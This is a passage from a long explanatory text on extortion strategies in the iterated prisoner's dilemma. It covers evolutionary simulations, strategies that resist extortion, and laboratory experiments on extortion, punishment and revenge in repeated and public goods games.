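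Suppose δ is 0.9 and the extortioner might agree to steady cooperation. The opponent gains by refusing if the extortioner gives way within seven rounds, because 1 a round for seven rounds and then 3 a round forever is worth more than 1.91 a round forever. The extortioner does better by holding out than by agreeing at once only if the opponent gives in within two rounds. The extortioner has more to lose from a standoff, so an opponent who can bargain is in a strong position.

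Press and Dyson answer that the extortioner can fix its strategy and stop monitoring the opponent's response. Refusal then can't make the extortioner change its strategy, so an opponent who knows this does best to cooperate. But if the opponent is first to commit to refusing anything but an even split, the extortioner does best to offer one. The theorem doesn't determine which player commits first.

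An extortioner also has to keep its strategy when switching would earn it more. Once the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner could earn 5 per round instead of 3.73 by always defecting. Extortion and full cooperation are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, even though full cooperation is the best reply to extortion. If the extortioner does switch to always defecting, an opponent who adapts will soon stop cooperating.

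### Extortion in evolving populations

When two extortioners meet, each demands three times the other's gain. Both demands can be met only if neither gains anything, so each earns 1. This matters little to an extortioner facing a single victim, but a great deal in a population where successful strategies spread, because successful extortioners increasingly meet each other.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, tested an equalizer, a strategy that holds every opponent to an average payoff of 2. It averages 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, so it wins every match. But the equalizer earns only 2 against itself, while win-stay, lose-shift earns 3 against itself. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore earns more on average in any mix of the two, and the equalizer dies out, as it also did in simulations with 1,024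 agents. The extortion strategy with a factor of 3 does no better, since it earns 1 against itself and 2.36 against win-stay, lose-shift.

Extortioners can survive among unconditional cooperators. With the running payoffs, the two strategies earn the same when extortioners make up four-ninths of the population. Above that share, extortioners earn less than cooperators because they meet each other too often. Unconditional defectors can invade this mix, since they earn 5 from each cooperator and lose nothing by meeting an extortioner.

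Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion can nevertheless help cooperation to evolve. In a population of constant defectors, an extortioner earns exactly what everyone else earns, so its strategy can spread by chance. Once defectors are rare, win-stay, lose-shift can replace the extortioners. When the researchers allowed every memory-one strategy, evolution favoured extortion only in small populations, about ten players or fewer with the payoffs they used. In a population that small, a player can get ahead by lowering a rival's score as well as by raising its own.

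Extortioners do much better when their victims belong to a separate population, because they then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the symbionts that live inside them. If both evolved at a similar speed, neither could extort the other. If the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first, but in the long run the hosts evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. The hosts did better because they evolved more slowly, which in effect committed them to their strategy while the symbionts adapted to it.

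Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found zero-determinant strategies that do thrive within a single population. When payoffs fall below 3, the reward for mutual cooperation, a player using one of these generous strategies bears the larger share of the shortfall. With the strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), for example, the player falls short of 3 by twice as much as the opponent does. A constant defector earns 1.89 against this strategy and leaves the generous player with 0.78, but the defector would have earned 3 by cooperating.

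Stewart and Plotkin started simulated populations of 100 players with extortion strategies and let them evolve among zero-determinant strategies. The populations moved towards generosity. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, populations spent more than a hundred times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Generosity had also done better in Stewart and Plotkin's earlier tournament. Dyson remarked on Edge that their extortion strategy won many matches but scored poorly overall, while their generous strategy won few matches but scored well overall.

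These results depend on players being unable to recognise each other. Adami and Hintze also considered equalizers that identify one another by a tag and cooperate among themselves. These equalizers can displace constant defectors if they start as more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with each other, the equalizers need to start as more than 69%. Victims might also copy the tag, so Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived.

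### Strategies that resist extortion

Always defecting stops an extortioner, but it also gives up cooperation with everyone else. Tit-for-tat cooperates with willing partners and still holds an extortioner to a payoff of 1. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) defines a class of strategies whose long-run average payoff is never below the opponent's. Tit-for-tat, constant defection and extortion all belong to it, so being unbeatable in this sense is a poor guide to how much a strategy earns.

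Chen and Fu proposed a different kind of resistance, which they call unbending. An extortioner who faces a fixed unbending strategy earns most by lowering its extortion factor to 1, which means offering a fair split. The generous strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) has this property. Against it, an extortioner earns about 2.05 with a factor of 10, 2.2 with a factor of 3, and 3 with a factor of 1. The generous player earns 1.4 against a factor of 3, about half a point less than it would get by giving in. The loss lasts as long as the extortioner persists, but an extortioner who tries to raise its own score will become fairer.

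An unbending player therefore gets an adapting extortioner to play fairly in the same way that an extortioner gets an adapting victim to cooperate, by arranging the payoffs. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes several classes of unbending strategy and finds that they can also steer opponents who react only to the last move. Depending on the class, these opponents learn to play like generous tit-for-tat or to cooperate fully. If both players are committed to their strategies, however, neither learns and both earn less than they could.

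Unbending players can also protect others. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) models populations in which players have fixed neighbours and use one of three strategies: unconditional cooperation, extortion, or PSO Gambler, an unbending strategy optimised by machine learning. The long-run share of PSO Gamblers stayed almost constant as the extortion factor rose, and they limited the damage to cooperation.

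With longer memories, players can combine more of these advantages. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes strategies that cooperate with their own kind and never let an opponent come out ahead. In a search of the strategies that remember three rounds and never randomize, only a tiny fraction qualified. One of them, CAPRI, resisted replacement by other strategies in populations of any size, though the analysis assumes no discounting of future payoffs.

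Larger comparisons also give little support to the idea that extortion is the best way to play. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) examined the largest known collection of strategies and found that some complex strategies with longer memories outperform zero-determinant ones. This is consistent with Press and Dyson's proof about memory, which covers a single pair of players, not total scores against many opponents. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every environment they tried.

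### Does extortion overcome retaliation?

The writer William Poundstone concluded on Edge that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". Others thought this went too far. The mathematician Mike Shulman admired the theorem but complained in a 2012 blog post, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, that it had been hyped and misinterpreted. Sigmund and Nowak objected to the word "evolutionary" in Press and Dyson's title because evolution happens to populations, while the opponents in the theorem are individuals who adapt.

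Poundstone's reading is partly right. The threats in the last section work because a would-be defector expects to lose by defecting. But against a committed extortioner, the victim loses by retaliating, so a victim who cares only about its own payoff will stop retaliating, even though it could do three times as much damage as it suffers. In this sense the extortioner has overcome retaliation. It doesn't need to hide its strategy, because a victim who understands it perfectly still has the same best reply.

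But the extortioner relies on retaliation too. When the victim defects against a cooperating extortioner, the extortioner's chance of cooperating next falls from 11/13 to 1/2. This retaliation makes full cooperation the victim's best reply. Both players can retaliate, and extortion succeeds when only the extortioner is willing to keep doing so at a loss. In *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, Roemheld (2013) concludes more narrowly that "mindless economic maximization" is open to extortion. He also shows that in some other games a victim can extort the extortioner. This is possible when a player can guarantee itself more than the worst payoff that the two can share. In the prisoner's dilemma both amounts are 1, so the victim cannot do this.

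Press saw a more hopeful possibility, in which two players who understand equalizers each set the other's payoff to 3 and agree to lower it if the other cheats. Neither can raise its own payoff by breaking the agreement. Punishing usually hurts the punisher, but here it doesn't as long as the other player keeps the punisher's payoff at 3. The incentive to cooperate this way is weak, however, because a player whose payoff the other has fixed gains nothing by keeping the agreement except avoiding later punishment.

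The evidence better supports the narrower reading, in which the theorem shows only that a committed player can exploit an opponent who adapts and does not bargain. Such opponents may be rare. Suppose an extortioner with a factor of 3 meets some opponents who will give in and others who play grim trigger. It earns 3.73 from the first group and 1 from the second, while steady cooperation would have earned 3 from either. Even if the first group gives in immediately, extortion earns more than cooperation only if that group makes up more than 73% of opponents. A simple learning algorithm might well give in, but whether people do has to be tested in laboratory experiments.

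## Laboratory experiments: repeated games and extortion

Extortion succeeds against an opponent who keeps adjusting their play to earn more, so whether it works on people depends on how closely they follow their own interest. Experimenters have studied this since the 1970s by having volunteers play the prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, a random draw with odds the players know decides whether the same pair plays another, so the experimenter controls δ.

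### Learning to respond to retaliation

Alvin Roth and J. Keith Murnighan introduced the random ending in 1978. In their experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 19% when δ was about 0.1 to only 36% when it was about 0.9, and Roth later called the early results equivocal. Their subjects had little chance to learn because they played a single repeated game at each δ. In later experiments, people played many games in a row, and cooperation rose much more with δ.

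Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 of these later papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices, to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found with more experienced subjects. Roth and Murnighan's payoffs are equivalent to a temptation of 4 instead of 5 in the running example, so grim trigger deters defection if δ is at least 1/3.

| Estimated first-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
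|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time and respond little to the continuation probability δ. With practice, they learn to defect when the game will probably end soon and to cooperate when it will probably continue. Experienced players also cooperate more when the game ends at random than when it has a known last round and the same expected length, which is consistent with backward induction.

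In the fifteenth game, 17% of subjects cooperated in the first round when δ was below the equilibrium threshold, compared with 53% when it was above. A δ above the threshold is therefore close to necessary for widespread cooperation, but it isn't sufficient, since almost half of these experienced players still defected.

Cooperation also varied widely above the threshold. In one experiment with very little cooperation, δ was 0.75 and the payoffs were equivalent to those in the running example, except that the sucker's payoff was −15 instead of 0. That change leaves the threshold at 0.5, but a player must now be 80% confident, rather than 20%, that the other player will cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile.

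This required confidence explains cooperation better than the threshold does. When the required confidence was at most 50%, which makes cooperation risk-dominant, 63% of subjects cooperated in the first round of the fifteenth game, compared with 20% otherwise. Within the risk-dominant games, cooperation fell by about eleven percentage points for each ten-point increase in the required confidence. Many of those who defect may therefore be protecting themselves against exploitation, though their moves look the same as an exploiter's. Most subjects still defected in some of the risk-dominant games.

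Working out which strategies people use is harder, because an experimenter sees only their moves. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked subjects for their strategies directly. Most subjects left some of their moves to chance, but over time their strategies shifted towards tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection, three strategies that other researchers had already inferred from people's moves. All three hold an extortioner to 1 point a round, so extortion should do badly against experienced players if they treat an extortioner as they treat each other.

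### Playing against a known retaliator

A person who defects against another person may be greedy, afraid or wrong about how the other will respond. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed the uncertainty about the other player by having subjects play against a program and telling them that it followed grim trigger and what that meant. The payoffs were 120, 75, 30 and 15 points, which again put the threshold at 0.5.

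The experiment included two groups of university students and one group of online workers. In the first student group, first-round cooperation rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. This is a sharper response than people show with human partners, so removing doubt about the opponent helped. But in about a quarter of the games at δ = 0.7, a student still defected against an opponent who was certain to retaliate. Defecting from the start was worth an expected 190 points, 24% less than the 250 points from steady cooperation.

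Only 1% to 3% of the subjects in each group made the best choice every time, and 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time. About half of the subjects in two groups, and 40% in the third, cooperated at least once after they had triggered permanent defection, when cooperating could only lose them points.

Another common mistake, which Duffy and colleagues call end-timing, was to cooperate for a while and then defect in the hope that the game was about to end. Like defecting at the start, this can't raise a player's earnings on average when δ is above 0.5, yet people did it more as they gained experience. Some evidence suggested that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking also did it more, even though they made fewer mistakes overall.

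Some of these errors favour cooperation. All three groups cooperated in the first round more often than was optimal. At δ = 0.1, 26% of the online workers cooperated, although defecting would have earned them more and hurt nobody. People who pass up a profitable chance to exploit others may therefore be confused rather than kind. People may also exploit others when it is unprofitable because they misjudge the odds, even if they know exactly how the other side will retaliate.

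Some of the doubt returns when people are told less about the program. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play online against learning algorithms that either imitated human play or maximised profit. People's cooperation depended on which kind they faced, and the theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted their behaviour better when the algorithm maximised profit.

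### Extortion programs against people

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested how people respond to a program that, unlike grim trigger, is designed to get more than equal treatment, in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*. Sixty first-year biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, so ten cents correspond to one point in the running example. The researchers didn't tell the students how many rounds there would be or that they were playing a program.

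Two of the four programs were extortionate, with extortion factors of 3 and 1.5. The stronger one was the strategy from the last section with every probability of switching moves doubled, which leaves the three-to-one ratio unchanged. The other two were generous. When payoffs fell short of those from mutual cooperation, one lost three times as much as the student and the other lost one and a half times as much. Full cooperation was the student's best reply to all four.

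Both extortion programs outscored the students they played, but they earned less than the generous programs. The more demanding extortion program averaged 1.92 points a round and the other averaged 2.08, while the generous programs averaged 2.37 and 2.35. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortion programs and 68% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion programs never cooperated, compared with one student in thirty facing generous programs.

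Refusing to cooperate was in effect costly punishment, although the game had no separate punishment option. Against the stronger extortion program, cooperating ten percentage points less often cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program about 2.9 cents. Many students accepted this loss, although Press and Dyson's theory implies that a victim who cares only about money would not.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), at Zhejiang University in China, suspected that the German experiment had been too short and that students would have behaved differently had they known they faced a program. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, they told 64 students that the opponent was a fixed computer program and had them play 500 rounds, after which each further round had a 10% chance of being the last. Half of the students faced the stronger extortion program from that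 experiment and half faced the stronger generous one. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, which the researchers converted into cash.

| | Germany, 60 rounds, not told | China, 500 rounds, told |
|---|---|---|
| Students facing each strong program | 16 | 32 |
| Extortion program's average | 1.92 | 2.94 |
| Students' average against it | about 1.3 | 1.70 |
| Generous program's average | 2.37 | 2.26 |
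| Students' average against it | about 2.8 | 2.75 |
| Cooperation with extortion | 34% (both strengths) | 68% |
| Cooperation with generosity | 68% (both strengths) | 65% |

(The German students' averages come from their total earnings after subtracting a €10 attendance fee.)

In China, the extortion program earned 30% more than the generous one. Students learned to give in to extortion, cooperating in 56% of the first hundred rounds and 76% of the last hundred. Their cooperation with the generous program rose by about as much.

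Even so, extortion earned slightly less than the 3 points that steady mutual cooperation would have brought. Half of the 32 extortion programs averaged more than 3. Extortion outscored the generous program partly because the generous program was weak. Students cooperated about equally often with both, but the generous program took most of the loss when they didn't. Neither experiment included tit-for-tat, which retaliates without demanding a larger share, so neither can show whether extortion earns more than a strategy of that kind.

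### Why the two experiments disagree

The Chinese experiment differed from the German one in length, in what the students knew and in where they came from. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) separated these differences using 256 students in eight groups of 32. They varied the program, the number of rounds and whether students knew that they were playing a program. The results for 500 rounds with informed students are the ones reported in the 2015 preprint, so they don't replicate it. The other six groups provide the new evidence.

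| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Students knew the opponent was a program** | No significant difference | Extortion earned more |
| **Students did not know** | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin |

Nationality is an unlikely explanation, because the Chinese researchers got the German result when they copied the German conditions. Extortion worked only when students knew they were playing a program and had 500 rounds to respond to it. Students who didn't know cooperated less and less over 500 rounds, and knowing was not enough when the game lasted 60 rounds. This suggests that people have to be willing to give in and also need time to learn that doing so earns them more.

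Hilbe and colleagues had doubted that slow learning was the explanation, because students had learned to cooperate with their generous programs, which were just as complex as the extortionate ones and offered similar rewards for cooperating. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a generous program always cooperates in the round after the student cooperates, so the student quickly sees a result. The stronger extortion program does so only 54% or 69% of the time, depending on its own last move, so a student may need many rounds to notice that cooperation is rewarded.

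Their preferred explanation is that people reciprocate and care about fairness. Across the four programs, students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. More than half said in a questionnaire that equality had affected their decisions. Against a generous program, a student does best to cooperate whether the aim is to earn as much as possible or to equalise payoffs. Against an extortioner these aims conflict, because full cooperation maximises both the student's earnings and the gap between the two players' payoffs.

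The informed Chinese students reciprocated less. Those facing extortion for 500 rounds cooperated 78% of the time after the program cooperated and 61% of the time after it defected. People may not resent a machine for being unfair, especially when nobody receives the money it wins.

Another possible reason is that students who are told they face a fixed program know that holding out can't change its strategy. If they care only about money, they have no reason to hold out, whereas a student who suspects a human opponent does. Wang and colleagues leave open whether playing a computer is the same as playing a person with a fixed strategy, and their experiment can't settle it. To do so, researchers would have to tell some students that their opponent was a person who had chosen a strategy in advance, could not change it and would keep the winnings.

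It is hard to explain by bargaining alone why the uninformed students increasingly refused to cooperate over 500 rounds, because a patient bargainer should eventually notice that the opponent isn't giving way. Resentment is a better explanation, and so is the habit of copying the other player's last move, which leads to mutual defection against an extortioner.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a state institution or a dominant firm with rigid rules can look like a machine to the people who deal with it. If they are right, people might give in to extortion by an institution on terms they would refuse from a neighbour. Wang and colleagues also expect that firms could program extortionate strategies into commercial AI products. Their experiment supports this only where customers know they are dealing with a program and deal with it often enough to learn how it responds.

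### When people extort each other

Unlike a program written to play extortion, a person has to think of the strategy, choose it and stick to it while the victim retaliates. Experimenters have found people doing this when they have power over the victim, when they receive a reward for winning, or when others can see their record of past cooperation.

#### Power over the victim

In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had 167 students play 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. In 29 groups, a central player played separate games with two partners while a third person waited and earned nothing. After every ten rounds, the central player could replace one partner with the person waiting. In 17 comparison groups, the central player had two partners and could not replace either.

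The researchers classed central players as extortioners if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made cooperation worthwhile for them. By this test, 13 of the 29 players who could replace partners were extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 who could not. The 13 extortioners averaged 27.1 cents per interaction, against 22.1 cents for the other 16 in that group. Their partners averaged 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

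Replacement made refusing to cooperate much more expensive. In the ordinary game, a victim who refuses still gets the 10 cents of mutual defection, but a replaced player gets nothing for at least ten rounds. Partners who cooperated half the time or less faced a 51% chance of replacement, compared with 17% for those who cooperated more. A few partners tried to resist an extortioner and usually lost their place soon afterwards. According to the questionnaires, many replaced players regretted their early defiance by the end.

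The 5-cent difference between extortioners and other central players may overstate what extortion would have earned the others. The researchers assigned power at random, but players chose whether to extort, and some may have done so because their partners seemed easy to exploit. Extortioners also earned less than the 30 cents that full mutual cooperation would have paid. Sixteen of the 29 powerful players didn't extort at all, even though they had the means to suppress retaliation.

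Elections can put extortionate players in charge. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups would lose their money unless their joint contributions reached a target. Voters chose representatives who held back their own group's contributions and left the other groups to make up the difference. The other groups had good reason to pay, since they would lose their own money if the target was missed.

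#### A reward for coming out ahead

Without such an advantage, people seem to extort rarely. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 102 German students play 49 rounds in pairs with the same payoffs. In 15 pairs, the students played only for these payoffs. In 18 pairs, one student chosen at random could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In the remaining 18, either student could win the bonus.

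The researchers saw no sign of extortion in the pairs without the €10 bonus, and nine of those 30 students behaved like generous players. With the bonus, cooperation fell from 55% to 35% and mutual defection rose from 24% to about 45% of rounds. In the pairs where only one student could win the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible students won it. Their partners often defected in response, but the extortioners kept extorting. When only one student could win the bonus, the extortioners became less likely to return cooperation as the game went on.

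This resistance made extortion unprofitable in the game itself. The extortioners earned less from the 49 rounds than the generous players did in the pairs without a bonus, but the €10 bonus more than made up for this loss. The bonus was larger than the roughly €9.30 that the average student in the bonus groups earned from playing. Becks and Milinski compare it to a promotion that only one of two colleagues can get.

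The label "extortion" needs some caution because the researchers looked for extortion only among players who had earned at least 10% more than their partners, so they partly selected players by their success. They also acknowledge that the behaviour only resembled extortion as Press and Dyson define it. The effects of the bonus on cooperation and earnings don't depend on which players were labelled extortionate, because the researchers compared whole groups.

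After the game, students rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players received an average of 2.0, while extortioners who alone could win the bonus received 5.1. The experiment ended there, so this dislike did not reduce the extortioners' earnings. Extortioners might have lost future business in a market where people choose their partners.

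#### A visible record

A visible reputation can also help an extortioner. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a trust game in which only one of the two roles can gain by exploiting the other. The victim does best to cooperate as long as the other player cooperates more than a quarter of the time. An extortioner can therefore cooperate in, say, three rounds out of four and still be worth trusting. This strategy is much easier to think of than Press and Dyson's, which is defined by four probabilities.

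Players met a new partner each round. Some victims could see how often their partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds, while others saw only the partner's last move. When victims saw the longer history, 10 of the 29 potential extortioners earned more on average than they would have from mutual cooperation. When players instead submitted a strategy for a computer to carry out, 17 of the 29 did. When victims saw only the last move, none of the 27 potential extortioners earned more than mutual cooperation would have given them by either method, although many tried.

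The long record works because it lets victims distinguish limited exploitation from constant defection. A victim who sees only a single defection can't tell which it is and withdraws. Someone with a record of 75% cooperation is worth trusting, and both sides know that the trust will disappear if the record gets much worse. Better information usually strengthens retaliation, as it did for the merchants in Greif's account, but here it also let extortioners commit to a demand that victims would accept.

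### Students and small stakes

Most of these experiments used university students, who are younger and better educated than the average citizen. This may matter little for the finding that people play imprecisely, because the online workers in Duffy and colleagues' experiment came from a broader population and made much the same mistakes as the students. It may matter more for the German and Chinese extortion experiments, which used only students, because attitudes to unfair treatment may vary more across a society than errors in calculation do.

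The small stakes are a greater problem for the evidence on refusal. A German student who defected throughout against the stronger extortion program earned about €5.45 less over an hour than one who cooperated fully. Many people would pay that to avoid rewarding a bully, but fewer might pay a year's income. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no sign that multiplying all the payoffs by a constant changed cooperation. This suggests that raising the stakes from cents to dollars matters little, but it doesn't show how people would behave if their livelihoods were at stake.

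The experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled also offered only small gains from defecting. The largest corresponds to a temptation payoff of about 8 in the running example, far below 21, the level above which withdrawing cooperation no longer deters a defector at δ = 0.9. The experiments therefore show how people behave when the loss from retaliation can outweigh the gain from exploiting someone, which is often not the case in expropriation.

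Victims in the laboratory also generally can't negotiate, go to court or warn others, and in most of the experiments they can't leave. Wang and colleagues conclude that people facing such a strategy can't avoid extortion unless they can quit the game. Many workers, customers and traders can leave, as could the billionaires who left California before the wealth tax vote. When victims can leave, an extortioner risks losing the whole relationship, so high demands are riskier than they were for a program whose opponents had to stay for 500 rounds.

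## Laboratory experiments: punishment and revenge in groups

When a victim stops cooperating in a two-player game, only the two players lose, but in a larger group everyone else who has been cooperating loses too. Economists study this problem with the public goods game, in which several players decide how much of their own money to put into a common fund that benefits them all.

### Why withholding is a blunt weapon

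In the usual version, four players each receive 20 tokens and choose at the same time how many to contribute. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four. Each contributed token therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. A player always earns more by keeping a token than by contributing it, but the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything.

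| Who contributes all 20 tokens | Player A earns | Player B earns | Players C and D each earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Everyone except A | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| Only C and D | 36 | 36 | 16 |
| Nobody | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A player who contributes little or nothing while others contribute is a free rider. In the second row, A gains 12 tokens by free riding, and each of the others loses 8. Suppose B retaliates in the next round by keeping their own tokens too. B gains 12 and A loses 8, but so do C and D, who did nothing wrong. C and D can't easily tell B from a second free rider, so they have reason to stop contributing as well, and the group ends up in the bottom row.

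Costly punishment can be aimed at one player. If B can pay 1 token to take 3 from A, then B can cancel A's gain by spending 4 tokens, and C and D lose nothing. But C and D would also benefit if A reformed, so each contributor would rather leave the punishing to someone else. If everyone cares only about money and knows which round is the last, backward induction implies that nobody punishes or contributes in any round.

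### What players do when they can punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested this prediction on 112 students. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in one order or the other. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each group member had contributed and could then assign one another points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. If B, C and D each spent one token on punishing A in the example above, A's earnings would fall from 44 to 30.8, less than A would have earned by contributing.

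Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while others changed at random after each one.

| Average contribution out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The high contributions in the last round make sense if players expected punishment, because others could still punish a low contribution before the game ended. It is harder to explain why anyone paid to punish in the last round. Players did so even in sessions where nobody met the same person twice. Fehr and Gächter published a similar experiment in 2002, in which players had six rounds without punishment and then six with it. As Sigmund (2007) points out, a punisher in such a game knows that if a free rider starts contributing, only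 other people will benefit.

Punishment made free riding less profitable and less common. Fehr and Gächter identified habitual free riders as players who had contributed nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. When others could punish them, these players earned 16% less in stable groups and 24% less in changing ones. The loss came partly from the punishment and partly from their own contributions, which rose by 10 to 12 tokens a round.

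In stable groups, players who were punished for giving less than everything raised their contribution in the next round 89% of the time. *Punishment* notes that they may have done so only because the rest of the group was giving more. The switch between the two halves of the experiment is better evidence, because contributions jumped as soon as players gained the power to punish and dropped as soon as they lost it.

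### Does punishing pay?

In round one, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that couldn't. Stable groups that could punish were ahead by round four, but changing groups took until round nine. By the last round, punishment had raised earnings by about 20% in stable groups and 10% in changing ones.

A longer game should therefore favour punishment, and Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested this in 2008 by comparing games of ten and fifty rounds. In the long game, groups that could punish contributed more and earned much more. Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* reports Gächter's explanation that free riders soon learned their group included punishers, so the punishers rarely had to act. This changed in the final round, when people tried their luck or punished with impunity, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in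 the end*.

Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) doubt that the long-run benefit would carry over to real groups. In the laboratory, every player receives 20 tokens each round, however much damage the group did to itself in the round before. Real hunters who fight over a shirker, for example, are weaker for the next hunt, and a smaller catch weakens them further. Since groups punish most heavily at the start, this early damage could cancel the later gains.

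Even when punishment benefits the group, it may not benefit the punisher. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round. In some sessions, instead of cooperating or defecting, players could pay 1 unit to make the other player lose 4. In the more rewarding of two versions, the payoffs were equivalent to those in the running example except that the sucker's payoff was −1. The punishment option raised cooperation from 43% to 60% of moves in that version and from 21% to 52% in the other, but did not significantly change average earnings in either.

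The people who punished most tended to earn least. In the less rewarding version, the five highest earners never punished. High earners generally answered defection with defection, as tit-for-tat does, while low earners answered it with punishment, which sometimes provoked punishment in return.

This is good evidence against using costly punishment in pairs, where defecting back already harms only the person who defected, but it is weaker evidence about groups, where defecting back harms everyone. It also doesn't show that the threat of punishment was useless. Cooperation more than doubled in the less rewarding version, although players chose punishment in under 8% of moves. Since players didn't know whom they had been paired with, someone who never punished could still benefit from a partner's fear of punishment. The winners may therefore have earned more because the losers paid to keep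 the threat credible.

### When the exploiter can hit back

The early group experiments made it hard or impossible to retaliate against punishers. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added a stage in which players could punish those who had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. An earlier version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), reports that cooperation declined over time both in groups that stayed together and in groups whose members changed.

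Revenge protects an exploiter by making punishment more expensive, as a small calculation shows. B can spend 4 tokens to cancel A's gain from free riding. If A can then spend 4 tokens to take 12 from B, and does so a quarter of the time, B's expected cost rises from 4 tokens to 7. If A always takes revenge, it rises to 16. B bears this cost alone, while C and D share the benefit of a reformed A. A free rider known for taking revenge may therefore never need to, because nobody will punish them. An observer might then wrongly conclude that the group's members don't mind free riding.

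Revenge also weakens the case for punishment in long games. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that players in the fifty-round experiment had only limited ways to punish. When the two researchers allowed revenge, they found no evidence that group earnings rose over time relative to groups without punishment.

In a single round, revenge costs money just as punishment does, so a purely selfish free rider would not retaliate. Anger makes the threats of both punishment and revenge believable. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, analysed what players wrote to each other while deciding. Anger and similar emotions drove both the original punishments, in response to low contributions, and the counter-punishments, in response to being punished.

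But the damage depends on the rules. Cooperation and earnings have held up better in experiments where players could see the full history of who had punished whom and could punish unjustified revenge.

### Punishing the people who contribute

Some players punish people who contributed as much as they did or more, which economists call antisocial punishment. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same ten-round game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups stayed together, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Students in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham punished almost only free riders, while those in Muscat and Athens punished high contributors about as much as low ones.

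| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Most earlier experiments had taken place in the United States and western Europe, where punishment had always raised contributions in comparable games. The more antisocial punishment a city's students used, the less they contributed. The rank correlation was −0.90, where −1 would mean the two orderings were exact opposites.

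Revenge is a likely motive for punishing high contributors. Players did not learn who had punished them, but they had good reason to suspect high contributors, and across the cities as a whole people punished contributors more after being punished themselves. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) suggest that much of this punishment is retaliation in advance. In the usual game everyone punishes at the same moment, so a free rider who expects punishment cannot respond later in that round. When Nicklisch and Wolff allowed many stages of punishment, they found no sign that players punished members more generous than themselves in the first stage.

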